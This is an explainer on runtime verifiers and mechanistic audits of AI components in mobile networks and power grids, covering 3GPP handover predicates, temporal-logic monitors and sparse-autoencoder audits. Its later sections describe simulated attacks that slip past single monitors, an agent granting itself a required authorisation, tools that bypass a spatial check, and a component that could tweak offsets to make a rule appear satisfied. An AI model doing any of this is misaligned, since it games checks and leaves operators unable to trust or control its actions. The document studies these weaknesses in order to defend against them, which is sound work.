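# Runtime verification agents that check the reasoning of AI components in critical infrastructure

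## What is a verification agent, and what is it meant to catch?

A verification agent, or verifier, is separate software that audits how an AI component reaches its decisions. The AI component is the model that makes or supports an operating decision, such as which radio mast should serve a moving phone or how much reserve power a grid needs in the next few minutes. The verifier examines the component before the operator puts it into service and again while it runs, but does not do the component's work. It can raise an alert or, in some designs, block a decision. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) sets out a detailed design of this kind for mobile networks. Most of the evidence about such verifiers dates from 2026 and comes from laboratories and simulations rather than working infrastructure.

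### Where AI components sit in critical infrastructure

The US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses nearly the same wording and names sixteen sectors, including communications and energy.

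Much of the interest in AI for mobile networks concerns the radio access network, which consists of base stations and the software that controls them. O-RAN is an architecture with open interfaces that lets an operator add control applications to this part of the network. The applications run on two controllers. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which act on time scales of ten milliseconds to one second. The non-real-time controller hosts rApps, which work on time scales above one second and typically set the policies that xApps carry out.

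In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) built an rApp around a commercial language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ran it on a hardware testbed in Singapore with two indoor cells. They deliberately chose bad thresholds for handover, the transfer of a moving device from one cell to another. They then sent a 5G-connected robot dog along a path that repeatedly crossed the boundary between the cells, so its connection kept switching between them. The rApp flagged the pattern as abnormal, pulled the handover logs, read the configuration and recommended less sensitive settings, including a signal offset of 4 dB instead of 2. Its role was advisory, so a human operator approved the change and a separate orchestration layer applied it. The system that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in a network simulator in *Agentic Open RAN* acts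 without a person approving each step. Its language-model rApp turns an operator's goal into numerical policies, and xApps enforce them by moving phones between cells and putting idle cells to sleep.

Power grids also have both AI components that act and ones that only advise. Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, describes an AI tool that determines how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while the people in the control room keep an overview. Control energy is the reserve that keeps production and consumption in balance from moment to moment. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has an AI tool that only recommends switching actions to relieve congested lines later the same day or the next (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts this tool among the first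 AI-based decision aids in the control rooms of transmission operators and notes that these aids still only assist.

An operator can stop a bad recommendation from an AI component before it affects the grid, at least if the operator can tell that it is bad. If the component acts directly, no operator reviews the action first, so any check has to be automatic and quick. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make harmful decisions on its own, and that there might then be no way to understand its reasoning or fix the problem. This warning applies to both kinds of component.

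### Runtime verification in its classical form

Runtime verification means watching a running system and testing its behaviour against a rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it in terms of checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A run is the whole sequence of states or actions that the system goes through, and it may never end. An observer only ever sees a finite beginning of the run, called a trace. A monitor reads a trace and returns a verdict, either live (online monitoring) or from a recording (offline monitoring).

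Two verdicts are not enough, because the trace is unfinished. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the exact rule for three. Call the trace so far *u* and the property φ. The verdict is:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- violated, if no continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- undecided (they write "inconclusive") in every other case.

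One example is a property of the form "nothing bad happens before initialisation". For the Singapore rApp, a more concrete property would be that no configuration change happens until the operator has approved. If the log shows a change before any approval, the property is permanently violated, whereas if the approval comes first, it is permanently satisfied. Until one of these happens, the verdict is undecided, and a monitor that returned "satisfied" would mislead its users because the next event could be an unapproved change.

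The example also shows how much depends on the wording of the property. After the first approval, the verdict stays at "satisfied" even if the tenth change goes through without one. An operator who wants approval for every change has to write a different property. Some properties never get beyond "undecided". No log can settle whether "every alarm eventually clears", because later events could still go either way. If the property sets a deadline, such as "within five minutes", a monitor can report a missed deadline as a violation, but it still can't confirm that every future alarm will clear in time. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to timed properties for this sort of case. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues again that runtime observations are beginnings of infinite behaviours and that treating them as completed traces is a mistake.

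Runtime verification needs less information about a system than related methods do. Model checking, for example, needs a complete model of the system because it examines every possible execution in advance. A runtime monitor checks only the execution that actually occurs, so it also works on a black box whose internals nobody has modelled. However, finding no violation in one execution doesn't prove that the system will behave correctly in situations that have not yet come up. In its basic form, runtime verification only detects violations, and engineers have to add any mechanism for repairing or stopping something.

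### What changes when the monitored system is a learned model

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) points out that agents built on language models lack the deterministic logic and manageable number of states that traditional verification assumes. The same input can lead to different actions, and these differences add up over many steps. AgentGuard, a proof of concept that Koohestani applied to a software-repair agent, therefore replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. It records the agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into transitions between states that a developer has defined by hand, and estimates each transition's probability from the observed frequencies. A model checker then computes quantities such as the probability that the agent will ever finish its task. This stays within the classical framework, since Leucker and Schallhart already allowed monitors to return a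 number between 0 and 1.

AgentGuard still monitors behaviour, though. A verifier meant to check reasoning has to work without the definitions that ordinary software provides. In ordinary software, the trace consists of variables with agreed meanings, so a monitor can test whether "approved" is true because a programmer defined "approved". A neural network's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Before a verifier can test whether the component took the handover condition into account, somebody has to find out by experiment which numbers represent that condition. Any uncertainty in the experiment carries over to the verdict. If the numbers were matched to the wrong concept, the verdict can be wrong even when the monitor's logic is correct.

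### Three things that people call "reasoning"

Engineers who propose to check an AI component's reasoning mean different things by "reasoning." The robot dog's handover problem illustrates the differences, since all of these meanings apply to it.

*Internal activations* are the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output, and Jiang and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean these. They look for features, components of the activations that may correspond to a recognisable concept, and check whether the right features were active when the model decided. For the handover problem, a verifier would check whether the model internally represented the signal comparison that triggers a handover. Jiang and colleagues state that the verifier must be able to read the activations of the component it audits. Many operators will not have this access, because a commercial model such as the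 one in the Singapore testbed runs behind an interface that does not expose its activations. Their method also covers only components based on language models, and they say it does not extend to the regression, tree-based and reinforcement-learning components that are common in radio networks today.

*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces before its answer. The Singapore rApp generated an explanation that repeated handovers came from signal differences of less than 1 dB and that the current settings were too sensitive. Ngo and colleagues call such an explanation a causal reasoning trace, and an operator can read it without special access. But the text is itself an output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation.

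The third meaning is *the chain of evidence and claims* behind an action: which measurements the component used, which tools it called, and what it concluded from each result. In the Singapore case, this would be the log entries, the configuration values and the recorded approval. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) bases a design rule for power systems on this meaning. A numerical result may reach the operator only if a trusted tool, such as a power-flow solver, computed it and the result then passed an explicit check. One of the paper's reasons is that a language model writes correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so nobody can tell them apart by reading. This kind of check does not examine what happened inside the model.

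A component can pass one of these checks and fail another. It could cite genuine log entries and write a sensible diagnosis even though its internal computation responded mainly to an incidental label in the event data. It could also base its decision on the right internal features when someone had forged the measurement they responded to. An operator therefore learns little from the claim that a verifier "checks the reasoning" without knowing which of the three the verifier reads.

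### Same test results, different reasons

Operators can already evaluate an AI component by running conformance tests, running it in shadow mode, where its decisions aren't carried out, introducing it in a small part of the network first, or rejecting outputs that break a rule. Jiang and colleagues observe that all of these methods mainly test what the component does. A component can pass a test either because it follows the condition in the technical specification or because it relies on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data.

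An invented example makes the argument concrete. Suppose the rule is to hand a phone over when the neighbouring cell's signal is at least 3 dB stronger than that of the serving cell. One component computes this comparison. Another has picked up a shortcut: it hands over whenever the serving cell's signal drops below −105 dBm, and never looks at the neighbour. (Signal strength in dBm is a negative number here, and closer to zero means stronger.)

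| Situation | Serving cell | Neighbour cell | Component that follows the rule | Component with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a cell, in the recorded data | −112 dBm | −104 dBm | hands over | hands over |
| Close to the mast, in the recorded data | −85 dBm | −101 dBm | stays | stays |
| Coverage hole, not in the data | −112 dBm | −115 dBm | stays | hands over |
| New small cell nearby, not in the data | −85 dBm | −78 dBm | hands over | stays |

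If the recorded data contain only situations like the upper two, the components get the same score on every test drawn from those data, however large the test. They behave differently when the operator installs a new cell or a phone enters a coverage hole.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that output testing cannot tell the two apart, which is a little too strong. A tester who suspected this shortcut could expose it by writing a test case for the coverage hole. But the tester has to guess the shortcut first, which is difficult because a model trained on many signals might rely on any of them, or on a combination no engineer would think to try.

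Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a simple program could recompute the 3 dB comparison for every decision and catch both mistakes in the table as they happen, without inspecting the model's internals. Jiang and colleagues reply that such a program checks only the decision, not the reasoning behind it. That is true, but when the rule fully determines the decision, the internal audit mostly adds early warning. It could flag the shortcut in the first row while the decisions are still correct. An internal audit seems more useful when the rule is one of several considerations, because a checker can then confirm that the specification permits a decision, but not that the component took the condition into account.

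They give two reasons for early warning in a network. Mobile networks carry emergency calls and industrial control, so a component that starts to fail when conditions change affects those services directly. Networks are also moving towards chains of AI agents, where each agent uses the previous one's output. An early error can then pass through all the later agents while the final output still looks plausible.

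It is not known how common the problem is. Jiang and colleagues write that a component with a shortcut *may* fail when conditions change, and they list the share of shortcut decisions on real traffic as one of the quantities still to be measured. Their experiment, on recorded LTE signalling, tests only whether one model's decisions depend on particular internal features.

Their verifier checks for two kinds of fault. A shortcut is a decision that the component reached without using the condition that should govern it, even if the decision is correct. They call the second kind a routing failure, in which the component detected the condition internally but made a decision that conflicts with it. In the handover example, the features for "neighbour is stronger" would be active, but the phone would stay connected to its current cell.

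### Why the verifier only audits

Jiang and colleagues divide the work between an action agent, which perceives the state of the network and acts on it, and a verification agent, which audits action agents and configures nothing. In an O-RAN network, the verifier would be an xApp that runs beside the audited xApps and reads their activations. An rApp on the slower controller would maintain the technical rules used as the reference and pass alerts to the operator. If a decision has to wait for the verifier's approval, the check must fit into the same window as the decision, ten milliseconds to one second. Jiang and colleagues expect the check's overhead to be low enough, but nobody has measured it on a real platform.

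The separation follows the standard engineering practice of independent verification, and it limits the damage a faulty verifier can do. Since the verifier cannot make decisions, the most harm it can do by intervening is to block a good one. The network then falls back on the conventional logic of the mobile standards and loses whatever the AI component would have gained. Jiang and colleagues argue that if the verifier misses a fault, the network is no worse off than it would be without an audit.

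That last step depends on the operator keeping every other safeguard in place. An operator that shortens the shadow-mode trial, or lets a component act where it used to advise, because it now has a verifier, has more to lose from a missed fault than before. The verifier's independence also has a technical limit. Its rules come from published standards, but the tool that translates activations into features is itself a learned model, so that tool needs the same kind of scrutiny as the component being audited.

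## How is a technical rule turned into something a machine can check?

A verifier can call a decision a shortcut only if it can determine which condition should have governed the decision and whether that condition held at the time. Jiang and colleagues supply this information through predicates. A predicate is a short program that takes the measurements in a given situation and returns true or false for one condition from a technical rule. The approved, versioned collection of predicates is called the predicate library. Engineers use the predicates before deployment to find the features that are active when a condition holds, and the verifier uses them again at runtime to determine which conditions apply to a decision. A mistake in a predicate therefore causes errors in both steps, and the runtime check is unlikely to reveal it because it relies on the same program.

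### The A3 event as a predicate

Jiang and colleagues take their main example from the handover rules of 3GPP, the consortium that writes the mobile standards. Event A3 occurs when a neighbouring cell becomes better than a phone's serving cell by a set margin. It belongs to TS 36.331, the specification for radio resource control in LTE, the fourth generation of mobile networks. The 3 dB rule in the earlier invented example was a simplified version of it. The full condition, which *Event A/Event B* reprints from the specification, is:

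*Mn* + *Ofn* + *Ocn* − *Hys* > *Mp* + *Ofp* + *Ocp* + *Off*

The symbols have these definitions in 3GPP's *5.5 Measurements*, and the last column gives values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Mn* | measured signal of the neighbouring cell, without offsets | −94 or −93 dBm |
| *Ofn* | offset for the neighbour's frequency | 0 dB |
| *Ocn* | offset for the neighbouring cell itself | 0 dB |
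| *Hys* | hysteresis, a margin against brief fluctuations | 1 dB |
| *Mp* | measured signal of the serving cell, without offsets | −98 dBm |
| *Ofp* | offset for the serving cell's frequency | 0 dB |
| *Ocp* | offset for the serving cell itself | 0 dB |
| *Off* | offset for the event | 3 dB |

With a neighbour at −94 dBm, the left side is −94 − 1 = −95 and the right side is −98 + 3 = −95. The condition is false because the neighbour is exactly 4 dB stronger and the rule requires more than 4 dB. With a neighbour at −93 dBm, the left side rises to −94 and the condition is true.

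As a program, the predicate is a single comparison:

```
def a3_entry(Mn, Ofn, Ocn, Hys, Mp, Ofp, Ocp, Off):
    return Mn + Ofn + Ocn - Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off
```

If a programmer typed ">=" instead of ">", the predicate would give the wrong answer at −94 dBm and the right one almost everywhere else. A reviewer should therefore test a predicate with values exactly on the boundary.

Six of the eight inputs are settings that the operator chooses. According to RF Essentials, engineers tune the event offset, the hysteresis and a waiting time for each cell. If the settings trigger a handover too early, phones bounce between cells, and if they trigger it too late, calls drop. With an event offset of 2 dB, the value that the Singapore rApp recommended raising, the neighbour at −94 dBm would satisfy the condition. The predicate therefore has to read each cell's current settings, because a version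 with 1 dB and 3 dB written into the code would be wrong for cells with other settings.

This predicate alone also does not establish whether a handover decision is correct. When event A3 occurs, 3GPP requires the phone to send a measurement report, but the event clause does not oblige the network to hand the phone over. Jiang and colleagues expect the component to decide on a handover whenever the A3 condition holds. That is reasonable for test questions with one correct answer, but a live network might have a good reason to refuse, for example if the neighbouring cell is full. A verifier that treated every such refusal as a routing failure would raise false alarms. "If A3 holds, hand over" is a second rule that somebody has to write down and justify separately.

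### Rules that depend on earlier measurements

One true result from the predicate doesn't yet mean that the event has occurred. 3GPP requires the condition to hold for all measurements taken during a period called the time-to-trigger. Suppose this period is 320 ms, the serving cell stays at −98 dBm, and the phone obtains a new value for the neighbour every 80 ms:

| Time | Neighbour | Condition |
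|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −93 dBm | true |
| 80 ms | −93 dBm | true |
| 160 ms | −94 dBm | false |
| 240 ms | −93 dBm | true |
| 320 ms | −93 dBm | true |

A predicate that looks only at the latest values returns true at 320 ms, but the event has not occurred because the dip at 160 ms interrupted the wait. If the neighbour now stays at −93 dBm, the event can occur at 560 ms at the earliest, 320 ms after the condition became true again. A verifier with no memory of earlier values would therefore set the expected report time 240 ms too early.

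The phone also smooths its measurements before it evaluates the condition. Each new smoothed value is (1 − *a*) times the old smoothed value plus *a* times the latest measurement, where *a* = 1/2^(*k*/4) and the network sets *k*. For *k* = 4, *a* is one half. If the neighbour's smoothed value was −97 dBm and the latest measurement is −93 dBm, the new smoothed value is −95 dBm and the condition is false. A verifier that used the raw −93 dBm would evaluate the condition as true, even though both it and the phone applied the inequality correctly.

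Two further details in the 3GPP text depend on earlier events. The phone keeps a list of cells that have already triggered the event, and a cell stays on it until a separate leaving condition has held for the whole time-to-trigger. If the network changes the relevant measurement settings during the wait, the phone resets the timer. A verifier would therefore have to track the configuration messages as well as the signal values to reproduce the phone's behaviour.

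Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a handover trigger develops over successive measurements, so an audit of a live component has to judge each decision together with the ones before it. In their experiment, however, they judge each decision in isolation, using recorded tasks. Their predicates can read event flags stored with a task as well as signal values, so the logs already contain some of what a live verifier would have to compute.

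### Rules about procedures

Checking time-to-trigger only requires remembering one condition for a short time. Other rules describe whole procedures, where the correct response to a measurement depends on the stage the procedure has reached. In conditional handover, for example, the network prepares a handover in advance and gives the phone a criterion, and the phone carries out the handover itself once the criterion is met. Suppose the criterion is the A3 condition and the neighbour has been at −93 dBm for long enough. The phone should switch to the neighbour if the network has prepared it as a target, but send a report if the network has prepared nothing. The comparison is true in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the correct response.

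A state machine can represent the difference. It consists of a set of states, a starting state and a list of transitions, each with a condition that triggers it and an action that follows. A much simplified version for conditional handover would have the states "nothing prepared", "target prepared" and "handover under way". The verifier updates the state whenever it detects a relevant message, then applies the rules for that state. Jiang and colleagues say that conditional handover and dual connectivity, in which a phone uses two base stations at once, need a formal model of this kind.

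Temporal logic is often more convenient for rules about order and deadlines. It adds operators such as "at some point in the past" to ordinary true-or-false conditions, and some versions attach a time limit to them. For the Singapore rApp, a property covering every change would be "whenever a configuration change happens, an operator approved that change within the previous 30 minutes". This formula refers only to the past, so a monitor can decide it as soon as each change happens and never returns the verdict "undecided".

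### Splitting one rule among several monitors

A sentence in a policy can combine conditions that need different kinds of checks. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits such a sentence into up to three aspects. The spatial aspect covers where a vehicle or a data record may go, the temporal aspect covers order and deadlines, and the semantic aspect covers the meaning of text. A separate monitor checks each aspect, and all the monitors read the same stream of events.

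One of their cases shows why this can be necessary. A language-model agent plans medical evacuation flights. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and adds a mention of ammunition to the free text of the cargo list. Each step is allowed by itself. When the aircraft then crosses the line, it violates the rule that marked aircraft carry nothing outside their medical function. To detect the violation, the system has to track the aircraft's position, keep a record of the marking and read the free text.

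Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, which are, from best to worst, satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. A "presumably" verdict comes from a heuristic, such as a keyword match. The combined verdict is the worst of the individual ones, so one definite violation is enough to reject an action. The system also records which aspects led to the verdict, so an operator can see whether an action was refused because an approval was missing or only because of a suspicious word. The system first tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the verdict permits.

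Monitoring any single aspect let seven of nine simulated attacks on the evacuation agent succeed, and the best pair of monitors let three through. All three together blocked all but one, which was rated "presumably violated". The default setting passes such cases to a person, and a stricter setting blocked the attack. In 400 randomised scenarios, the full combination missed no attack and refused no legitimate mission, while the best pair missed 27.7% of the attacks. Kekatos and colleagues designed these attacks against their own rules, as they point out, and their keyword matcher would fail against an attacker who paraphrased. They tested simulated defence and data-protection agents, so the results are better evidence for the method of splitting rules than for how well it would perform in a network or a grid.

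They ran the temporal rules on two other monitors. MonPoly, an established monitor that supports time limits, reported violations at the same six moments as their own implementation. DejaVu, in a basic version without time limits, found five, missing the case in which all the approvals were present but a one-hour deadline had passed. A monitor of that type could check that a report came after the A3 condition became true, but not that the condition had held for the 320 ms time-to-trigger.

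### Extracting rules from the specification text

3GPP publishes its standards in prose, without formal models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications*, tried to recover state machines from this prose with language models. Their tool, SpecGPT, splits a specification into sections and asks five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to list the states and transitions in each. It keeps the transitions that most of the models agree on. To score the results, domain experts spent more than 210 person-hours building reference state machines for three 5G protocols. A transition counted as correct if both its states matched the reference exactly and the wording of its condition and action overlapped sufficiently.

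| Protocol | What it connects | Extracted transitions that were correct | Reference transitions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS | phone and core network | 91.86% | 90.43% |
| PFCP | session control and data forwarding in the core | 85.71% | 90.00% |
| NGAP | radio network and core network | 70.71% | 67.96% |

The vote made a large difference. On NAS, between 20% and 38% of the transitions that a single model listed were wrong, mostly because the text doesn't contain them. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for the state machines without giving them the text, the F1 score, which combines correctness and completeness, was only 14.87%, compared with 91.14% for SpecGPT on NAS. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than these five.

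Even the NAS result is not accurate enough for a verifier to use unchecked. About one in twelve extracted transitions was wrong, and a verifier that relied on an invented transition could accept a step that the standard forbids. About one in ten real transitions was missing, and a verifier without them would raise alarms about permitted steps. On NGAP, both error rates are around 30%. SpecGPT also doesn't produce predicates. It copies each condition from the specification as an English phrase, so someone still has to turn "no 5GMM context has been established" into a test on actual network data. But checking a draft is probably less work than writing one, and a run over the NAS specification cost about $2.70. Both matter because 3GPP updates its specifications five or six times a year, by Zhang and colleagues' count.

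Even perfect extraction would not be enough, because the specifications are sometimes contradictory. Rahman, Karim and Bertino (2024), in *CellularLint*, used language models to compare passages within the 4G and 5G specifications for NAS and for security. They report 157 inconsistencies, found with an accuracy of 82.67%. For example, after the network uses a particular error code to reject a phone's attempt to attach, one passage puts the phone in a state where it keeps trying to attach, while another puts it in a state where it searches for a network. Rahman and colleagues examined three open-source implementations and 17 commercial devices, and found that developers had made different choices and had sometimes picked the less secure one.

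If the library contains only one reading of such a passage, the verifier will flag a component that follows the other, even though the standard supports both. The study didn't cover TS 36.331, so it gives no specific reason to doubt the A3 clause.

### Who should approve a predicate

Jiang and colleagues want someone to check every automatically extracted predicate against its clause before it enters the library, and they suggest that operators and regulators ratify the library as a whole. They don't say how to divide the work. The vendor of the audited component could reasonably draft predicates but shouldn't have final approval, since a lenient predicate makes its product look better. A protocol engineer from outside the vendor can compare the program with the clause, and the operator has to confirm the local settings. Where two passages conflict, a reviewer can choose a temporary reading,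 but only 3GPP can correct the text.

A reviewer needs to test the code as well as read it. Kekatos and colleagues had a rule that data could go to a partner only after someone had authorised it. One part of their program looked up the authorisation under the partner's name, and another under the partner's security domain. None of their hand-written attacks exposed the mismatch, because the relevant one involved no authorisation. Randomly generated legitimate cases exposed it, because the system refused all 33. A reviewer should insist on generated tests that include permitted behaviour as well as violations. Because a new release can change a clause, each approval should apply to only one version of the predicate and one version of the specification.

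### Decisions that no predicate covers

The published library has 15 concepts. Five are bands of signal strength, one is "the neighbour is stronger than the serving cell", two cover whether or not the A3 event is triggered, one is the handover procedure, and three are mobility patterns built from these. Those 12 are based on LTE measurements and events. The other three describe deployment scenarios, which provide context for a decision but don't determine it. Jiang and colleagues state that the audit can check only decisions governed by concepts in the library.

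This is a small part of what AI components do in a radio network. The measurement clause of TS 36.331 lists at least 17 events, and A3 is the only one that Jiang and colleagues include among their concepts. Many of the others are simple comparisons with a threshold, so adding them would take little work. Procedures with several stages need the state machines described above, and 5G needs its own predicates. Some other decisions may have no numeric condition in any standard. For example, the xApps that Li and colleagues tested put idle cells to sleep to meet an operator's goals, and a predicate for that would have to come from the operator's policy. (Power grids have published limits that could serve as rules, but those mostly concern the effects of an action.) The share of live decisions that the 15 concepts would cover is unknown. Until someone measures it, a verifier should label uncovered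 decisions "not audited" so that nobody counts them as passed.

A rule in the library can also miss an action that has the same effect as the one it checks. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could place a protected record somewhere without going through the spatial check, so an agent could get around a correct rule. They also found that the agent could grant itself the authorisation that a rule required.

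A similar problem could arise with the A3 event. A component that may adjust cell offsets as well as order handovers could raise *Ocn* for the neighbour at −94 dBm from 0 to 3 dB. The left side of the inequality would become −92, making the condition true, and the rule would appear to justify a handover even though neither signal had changed. Kekatos and colleagues solved their version of the problem by recording who had issued each authorisation and ignoring those that came from the agent itself. A network verifier could likewise record who set each offset, and it would need a separate predicate to define when a component may change an offset.

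## How can a component's reasoning be certified before deployment?

Pre-deployment certification is an offline audit that an AI component must pass before the operator admits it to the network. Jiang and colleagues propose basing this audit on the component's internal activations, an approach they call mechanistic auditing. An auditor looks for features that are active when a condition from the specification holds, then removes those features and checks whether the component's decisions change. The auditor performs both steps once for each version of the component.

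### Finding the features that carry a concept

The auditor runs the predicates on a large set of test scenarios to label each scenario true or false for every concept in the library. The component then processes the same scenarios while the auditor records its activations. In the case study, these come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

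A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor unit for an audit. The auditor therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a second model that approximates each list of activations *x* as a sum of learned directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is that feature's strength on the current input. Most strengths are zero. Jiang and colleagues use a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring features, in their case 32. It has eight times as many features as the residual stream has numbers. Training minimises the approximation error without using the predicates, so the features may not correspond to 3GPP conditions.

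The auditor has to compare features with concepts to find which ones match. A feature is aligned with the A3 event, the handover condition from the previous section, if it is strongly active when the A3 predicate is true and weakly active when it is false. With many features and many concepts, some will appear to match by chance. The case study had roughly 300 active features at the first layer and 15 concepts, so there were about 4,500 comparisons. Even if no feature were related to any concept, testing each pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 225 matches. Jiang and colleagues use a test that allows for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction of this kind, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by that number, so a match would count only if chance would produce one at least as strong in at most about 0.001% of cases.

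This correction does not help when conditions tend to hold together. With the settings in the earlier worked example, A3 holds only if the neighbouring cell is more than 4 dB stronger than the serving cell. A feature that tracks only whether the neighbour is stronger will therefore be more active when A3 holds, and could be mistaken for an A3 feature. To tell the two features apart, the auditor needs enough scenarios in which the neighbour is stronger by only 1 to 4 dB.

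### Testing whether the decisions depend on them

A feature can represent a concept and still have no influence on the decision. To test for influence, the auditor removes the feature and reruns the component on the same scenarios. Jiang and colleagues do this by projecting the feature's direction out of the residual stream. For a single unit vector *d*, this replaces the activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*, so the later layers receive nothing along *d*.

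Removing many features at once harms almost any model, so a drop in accuracy proves little by itself. One control is to remove the same number of features, chosen at random from the same layer. Another is to remove only the features of one concept, such as A3, and compare the damage to handover decisions with the damage to all other decisions. The component passes if three conditions hold for every concept that is relevant to its decisions:

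- the concept has at least one aligned feature;
- removing the aligned features changes the decisions that the concept governs significantly more than removing random features does;
- the effect is specific to the concept, so other decisions suffer much less.

If the component passes, its aligned features become the baseline for auditing individual decisions at runtime. If its correct answers don't depend on such features, the verifier withholds it from the network, even if it scores well on benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues don't say how specific the effect has to be, so an operator would need to set a minimum ratio before seeing the results.

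### The LTE case study

Jiang and colleagues tried both steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they adapted to LTE signalling by training a few added weights. The 5,000 tasks are questions built from radio logs recorded in field tests. Some ask for a value from the measurements, some ask for a comparison, and some need several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 500 tasks to adapt the model and 3,500 to train the autoencoder, and held out 1,000 for testing. The adaptation raised accuracy on the held-out tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%.

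At the first layer, 151 features, about half of the active ones, were aligned with at least one concept. They covered 12 of the 15 concepts, all except the three deployment scenarios.

| Features removed | Tasks | Accuracy with nothing removed | After removing aligned features | After removing as many random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned features at the last layer | all held-out tasks | 59.2% | 4.2% | 46.8% (average of three draws) |
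| The 58 handover features | 200 handover tasks | 96% | 0% | changes by less than 2 points |
| The 58 handover features | 200 other tasks | not stated | 8.5 points lower | changes by less than 2 points |

At the last layer, removing the aligned features lowered the score by 55.0 points, about 4.4 times the 12.4-point drop from removing random ones. At the first layer, the ratio was about 2.4. Removing the handover features lowered scores on handover tasks about 11 times as much as on other tasks, a ratio Jiang and colleagues call selectivity. Selectivity was between about 5 and 13 for three other concepts, including A3, and about 10 for handover on a second model, Gemma-2-2B.

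Effects this large make it hard to argue that the removal simply broke the model, but they are not enough to certify a real component. The model is small, it gets two in five held-out tasks wrong, and the 59.2% comes from a single run with a fixed random seed. Jiang and colleagues also report selectivity for only four concepts, while a certificate would need a result for every concept that governs a decision.

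The number of aligned features doesn't indicate competence either. Across the eight models in the study, between 45% and 52% of active features were aligned, yet two of the models answered fewer than 10% of tasks correctly. This is probably because a model's activations reflect the measurements in its input whether or not the model can use them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem. An audit that only found aligned features would therefore be close to worthless, so certification has to rely mainly on the removal test.

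That test doesn't establish what the handover features represent. It compared tasks that involve a handover with tasks that do not, so the features might only register the topic of a question. Removing them could then make the model fail every handover question even if it had never compared the two signals. A stricter test would keep the wording fixed and change one number. With the serving cell at −98 dBm and the settings of the worked example, raising the neighbour from −94 to −93 dBm makes the A3 condition true, so the A3 features and the answer should both change. The drop to 0% is also a little odd, because a component that guessed between handing over and staying would be right some of the time. An accuracy of 0% could mean that the model gave the opposite answer every time or that it stopped giving usable answers.

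Projecting out one feature's direction also damages other features, because an autoencoder with eight times more features than dimensions must have directions that overlap. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with a handover feature of strength 2 along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature of strength 5 along (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (5, 4). Subtracting the handover feature alone would leave (3, 4), but projecting out its direction leaves (0, 4), which also removes part of the unrelated feature. The random control partly accounts for this, but it matches the aligned features only in number. If many of the random features are rarely active, removing them will change little. Random features with activity similar to that of the aligned features would make a fairer comparison.

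### How far to trust the sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder is the only learned part of the audit. Jiang and colleagues concede that public benchmarks do not yet establish that its features capture what a model computes. Most of the evidence on this question comes from general-purpose models, so it applies to a network component only by analogy.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each type recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly recovered the most common features. An audit that relies on an autoencoder could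 therefore miss the features for a rare condition, since they are likely to be rarely active.

They then used real language models, whose true features are unknown, to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained versions did almost as well on the usual measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

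The result is less damning than it sounds, because "close to random" here means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, from 0.72–0.74 with full training. They present their findings as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They also list negative results from 2025, in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks, underperformed in practical applications and depended heavily on their random initialisation.

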